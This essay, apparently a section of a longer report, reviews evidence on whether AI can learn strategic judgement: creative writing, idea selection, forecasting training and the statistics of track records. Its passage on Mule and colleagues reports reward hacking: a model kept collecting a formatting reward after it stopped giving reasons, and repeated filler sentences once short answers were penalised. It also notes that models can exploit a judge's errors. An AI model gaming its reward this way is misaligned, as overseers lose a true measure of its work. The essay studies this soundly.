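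Other evidence is mixed. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models' stories met the standards of a creative-writing test three to ten times less often than professionals' stories.

None of this shows that AI can write a best-selling novel, one of the milestones in AI Impacts' survey. A 450-word passage does not need a plot that holds together for 300 pages, and Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that the models of the time could not yet manage one. People had also chosen the authors and decided what would happen in each passage, so the experiment tested only how well AI carries out creative decisions that people have made.

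### Selecting what deserves to be made

Generating 100,000 words with a fine-tuned model cost $81 for a typical author, compared with $25,000 for one of the trained writers. A publisher could produce about 300 raw drafts for the price of one commissioned manuscript, before paying for editing, but would then need to know which draft was worth publishing.

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, compared AI rankings with those of human experts for 60 business models that AI had generated and 60 that people had entered in a competition. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combined AI rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

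Combining answers did not help in Csaszar and colleagues' venture tournament, where repeated runs of one model made the same mistakes. Doshi and colleagues varied the model, the prompt and the role they assigned it, which may have made the errors less alike. But they judged the answers against expert opinion rather than actual results.

The venture tournament is stronger evidence, because it measured success by the money products went on to raise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead there suggests AI can be good at predicting which gadgets and apps will attract buyers. It is less clear that this extends to novels or films, where a 500-word summary leaves out most of what people value.

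In a preliminary comparison by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4 rated creative texts more consistently than human experts did. Its ratings broadly agreed with theirs, though less closely than the experts agreed with one another. In another study they cite, GPT-3.5 gave more original answers when told to brainstorm first and then select, sometimes outperforming people. AI can therefore benefit from choosing among its own ideas, though Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues describe its skill at selection as "under-explored".

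Because readers disagree, selection is hard both to learn and to test. Agreement about the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among the trained writers, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. If 60% of readers prefer one of two manuscripts, a perfect judge of public taste will choose that one and still be wrong about the other 40%. A model would need many readers' opinions of each manuscript to learn which was more popular.

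The publisher also has to decide whose opinion to follow. A system trained to please general readers would have slightly favoured the prompted AI passages, while one trained to please the writers would have rejected most of them.

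## Whether judgement can be learned and tested when outcomes come late

A publisher can find out within weeks which of two manuscripts readers prefer. A board may wait five years to learn whether a market entry was right, and it makes too few such decisions to learn much from the results. This delay is a problem for each view of the threshold. For judgement to improve along with coding, developers need either a way to score it or evidence that gains on quickly scored tasks carry over. People who think human strategists are easy to outperform need a test that shows AI outperforming them. Felin and Holweg doubt that a system could learn to find a new strategy from any score based on the past. And an organisation that wants a track record before it delegates needs a way to build one.

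### Why forecasts are easier to learn from than commitments

Reinforcement learning improves whatever developers can score. A common method samples several answers to the same question, scores each one and makes the above-average answers more likely. Suppose a model forecasts four times whether hospitals in a region will start renting beds this year, giving probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If the hospitals do start renting beds, and the reward is one minus the Brier score, that single outcome is enough to score all four forecasts, at 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96. The average is 0.70, so training makes the last two more likely.

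Now suppose the model proposes four plans for entering Poland. The hospital-bed firm can carry out only one and cannot go back to try the others, so those three never get a score. Even the chosen plan gets just one result, which luck may have decided.

The small number of decisions is easier to overcome than the delay. One recent project trained a forecasting model on 2,113 questions. At five major decisions a year, the firm would need more than 420 years to make that many decisions. A thousand similar firms that pooled their records would reach that number in about five months, but they would still have to wait years for the outcomes.

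### The dispute over verifiability

Felipe Csaszar, in the debate published alongside *Can AI Do Strategy?*, thinks the decisive question is whether scholars can make strategy verifiable enough for AI to learn it. "Benchmarks are to strategy what loss functions are to learning," he writes (a loss function is the quantity that training tries to reduce). He wants three kinds of measurement:

- prediction tasks with known answers, such as how share prices react to a strategic announcement or how a product launch turns out
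- ratings by experts who compare plans from AI with plans from people
- tests of the qualities a board would want in a chief executive, including causal reasoning and attitude to risk.

Share prices react to a decision within days, but they reflect what investors believe about it, so a system trained on them could learn to recommend acquisitions that investors like and that later fail. Expert ratings have the same problem. Tests of reasoning don't require outcomes, but a high score means little until someone has shown that high scorers also make better commitments.

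Ozzie Gooen argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that people exaggerate the problem, since AI has also improved at parts of coding that are hard to check, such as writing simple code, documenting it well and fitting it into a larger program. This is a good answer to the claim that AI improves only where a computer can mark the work, but a weaker one to the problem of delay. An experienced programmer can read code and judge its clarity in minutes, far sooner than anyone could judge a ten-year research programme.

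Gooen also lists ways to check strategic skill without waiting for long-term outcomes. The stronger ones are forecasting, playing strategy games such as *Civilization 5*, and predicting what particular experts would conclude after deliberating. The lighter ones include checking arguments for consistency and comparing the answers of larger and smaller models. These checks would expose a careless adviser, but a system that predicts experts perfectly is no better than those experts, and a consistent argument can start from a false assumption.

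### How long a track record would take

Suppose a strategist is right 60% of the time when choosing between two equally likely options. A board wants a test that a coin-tosser would pass only 5% of the time and the strategist would pass 80% of the time. The number of independent decisions it needs is roughly

*n* = ((1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀))²

where *p*₀ is the coin's accuracy (0.5) and *p*₁ is the strategist's (0.6). The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 153 decisions. At five a year, the test would take some 30 years, plus the wait for the last results.

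The number of decisions needed depends heavily on skill. A strategist who is right 70% of the time needs 37 decisions, or about seven years, while one who is right 55% of the time needs 617, or more than 120 years. The formula assumes that the decisions are independent. If the five decisions made each year rest on the same view of the economy, so that their results correlate at 0.2, a strategist who is right 60% of the time needs about 275 decisions, or 55 years.

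By this standard, hardly any human executive has a record that proves skill. A chief executive who stays for eight years makes 40 such decisions and would have to get at least 26 right to pass at the same error rate. Someone with a true accuracy of 60% would pass about 32% of the time, and a coin-tosser about 4% of the time. If one executive in five had that skill and the rest were tossing coins, about a third of those who passed would have done so by luck. Boards therefore probably hire chief executives without a proven record, and they should acknowledge this if they reject an AI system for lacking one.

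An AI system can judge 153 decisions at different firms in a day, so the length of the test depends almost entirely on how long the outcomes take. An executive could judge the same decisions in about 26 hours, at ten minutes each. But showing that AI beats people requires more decisions than showing that it beats chance. If the system is right 60% of the time and the executive 50%, and their errors are independent, each would have to judge about 305 decisions.

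### Substitutes for waiting

Researchers have five main ways to get an answer sooner or more cheaply.

| Test | Wait for a result | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective tournament | Until the outcomes arrive | It favours decisions that resolve quickly |
| Simulation | Hours or days | A model can exploit rules that the real world lacks |
| Past cases hidden from the model | Hours or days | The answers can leak |
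| Expert panel | Days or weeks | Experts can agree and still be wrong |
| Model judge with hindsight | Short, once the outcome is known | The judge may share the model's biases or mistake luck for skill |

Prospective tournaments give the cleanest evidence, but they are practical only when outcomes come soon. The venture tournament could finish quickly because crowdfunding campaigns last only weeks.

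Researchers can repeat a decision in a simulation, which they can't do in real life. But Csaszar and colleagues point out that a simulation tests performance against payoffs fixed in advance. Running the Back Bay Battery exercise 153 times would show how well a model plays that one game, not how well it makes 153 different decisions. The introductory essay to *Can AI Do Strategy?* notes that the exercise also leaves out live rivals, office politics and changes in what the firm's stakeholders want.

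Past cases are plentiful, but keeping the answers from a model is difficult, especially if it can search the web. For a test on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, blocked websites likely to give the answer, removed material dated after the forecast, and had a Claude model check each remaining result for hints. Strict filtering can also leave a model with outdated information. In one published record, an agent forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran that month. The filter rejected the pages it tried to open, so it relied on an article from August 2024 and wrote in its notes as if the 2024 American election were still to come. It put the chance of a meeting at 20%. No meeting took place, so it received an excellent Brier score of 0.04 despite the outdated information.

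Agreement among experts can make a panel look more reliable than it is. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), experts voting in groups of five did no better than chance at picking the better research idea. Each expert agreed with the group's majority 75% of the time on average, compared with about 69% if all five had tossed coins.

A model judge that is shown the outcome can assess a decision that no formula could score, as Anthropic's judge did for research sessions. But if a sound plan with a 70% chance of success fails, a judge shown the failure may find faults in the plan. Hiding the outcome removes that bias, but also the judge's main advantage. Using a judge from another company reduces the risk that the judge and the model it assesses share preferences, though by less than it once did if models are becoming more alike.

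*Can AI Do Strategy?* suggests scoring the reasoning instead of the outcome, for example by the breadth of the options, the validity of the analogies or how well confidence matches accuracy. Breadth alone is a doubtful measure, because chatbot users in Kanis and colleagues' experiment considered more factors but did not clearly make better choices.

### What training on real outcomes has achieved

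Developers can train on delayed outcomes when the delay is short. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores a model's forecasts, fills in the rewards once the events have happened and updates the model. Three open-source agents became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, one of Alibaba's open models, on events whose outcomes were already known. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and the model beat a Qwen3 model seven times its size on Metaculus questions.

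Afifi and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model to do its own research as well as to forecast. It learned to search less (2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8), and the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell by 31%. It scored 0.254, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model of November 2025, at about a twentieth of the running cost. However, answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than either model, and market prices scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by leaving out questions that were nearly settled according to market prices. Even so, the result shows that a model can become much better calibrated and still score no better overall than answering 50% every time.

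Other researchers have trained models to predict which research will succeed, a task closer to strategic foresight. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 past comparisons between ideas, and its accuracy on later comparisons rose from about 51% to 77%. Its advantage over human experts is less certain than the headline result suggests, because that comparison covered only 45 pairs. The system got 29 right and the experts' majority vote got 22, a gap of about one and a half standard errors. Using the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, gave 27 correct answers. On unpublished ideas, the system was right on 21 of 33 pairs, and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Both tests were small by the standard of 153 decisions.

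*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller Qwen3 model. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. The trained model scored 77.1% on language research, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

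Mule and colleagues' attempts to make the model explain itself show how training can go wrong. In one version, the model stopped giving reasons partway through training but still received the reward for correct formatting. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another version learned to say that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

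Where no experiment can show whether a judgement was right, researchers have compared it with the collective judgement of a field. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published a study, from a short pitch that left out its methods and results. In management research, the best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of journal editors and board members and 25% for guessing. The majority vote was based on only about three ratings per pitch. The model may also have learned which topics leading journals tend to publish, which would help an author choose a journal but not a firm choose a product.

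Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. Training raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy at picking the more cited of two papers from 69.7% to 82.7%. They then used this model as the judge when training a second model to propose research ideas. Evaluators preferred the second model's ideas to those of untrained models, but nobody has yet seen how the ideas perform. The second model can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes consistently.

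Developers have begun to train models on rubric scores for open-ended work that has no outcome to wait for. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a judge, often another model, awards points for each one met. Almost any task can be scored this way if someone can write down what good work looks like. Two of these studies suggest that this is hard to do for judgement. Gong and colleagues gave 11 leading models of early 2026 instructions drawn from experts, and the models averaged only 31.1% on the management pitches. Mule and colleagues trained their small model to imitate rubric-style assessments by GPT-5, keeping only those that had reached the right answer, and it still scored about 25%. Using rubric scores as the reward might work better, but neither study did this.

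### Whether the gains carry over

Gains carry over best to new cases of the same kind. Tong and colleagues report that their model was right 83.1% of the time on papers from 2025, published after those in its training data, and that its judgement also extends to fields absent from that data.

The evidence from experiments is less encouraging. Mule and colleagues' model led GPT-5 by 16 points in language research, but in fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Versions trained to reason before answering scored up to 49%, so reasoning may help a little with unfamiliar problems. All versions did far better than the same model before training, but part of that gain came because they stopped changing their answers when the order of the ideas was swapped.

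One of the reasoning versions scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' separate set of research ideas. This is good evidence that it had not just memorised the quirks of one dataset, but the ideas still came from AI research. None of these studies tested whether training a model on forecasts or research results made it better at choosing commitments for a company. Most also gave the model the options to choose from. Tong and colleagues' second model proposed its own research ideas, but until someone carries them out, it is unclear whether this kind of training helps a model invent a good plan.

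### Results that would favour each view

If judgement improves along with other capabilities, each new general model should choose better than the last, even in fields where nobody has trained it to choose. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general model from 2026, predicted citations almost as well as Tong and colleagues' specially trained model (81.6% against 82.7%), but leading models did little better than chance on Gong and colleagues' management pitches.

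Gong and colleagues' best model for management had only four billion parameters, tiny by current standards, which is consistent with the view that humans are easy to outperform at this task. A prospective test on several hundred real commitments would be more convincing, particularly if it included a crude rule such as adding up a few ratings. If the rule beat most executives and larger models barely beat the rule, that would support the same view.

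Felin and Holweg's claim needs a test on plans that most experts had dismissed. The claim would gain support if trained systems could identify the successful plans among ordinary ones but did no better than chance among dismissed ones. The test would have to be very large. If one dismissed plan in fifty succeeds, researchers would need 7,650 of them to observe 153 successes. Researchers could run a version of the test sooner on models trained only on old texts, once those models are large enough for a failure to be informative.

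Better forecasts alone cannot show whether the threshold lies in delegation, which is a question about organisations. Karim Lakhani, another contributor to the debate in *Strategy Science*, calls for rigorous clinical trials of AI in working companies. Firms could assign comparable decisions at random, letting the system advise on some and decide others. If results improved much more where the system decided, the right to act would matter more than the quality of the advice. The hospital-bed firm could run such a trial on rental discounts within months. A trial on acquisitions would need hundreds of firms willing to give the final say to either the board or the system at random.
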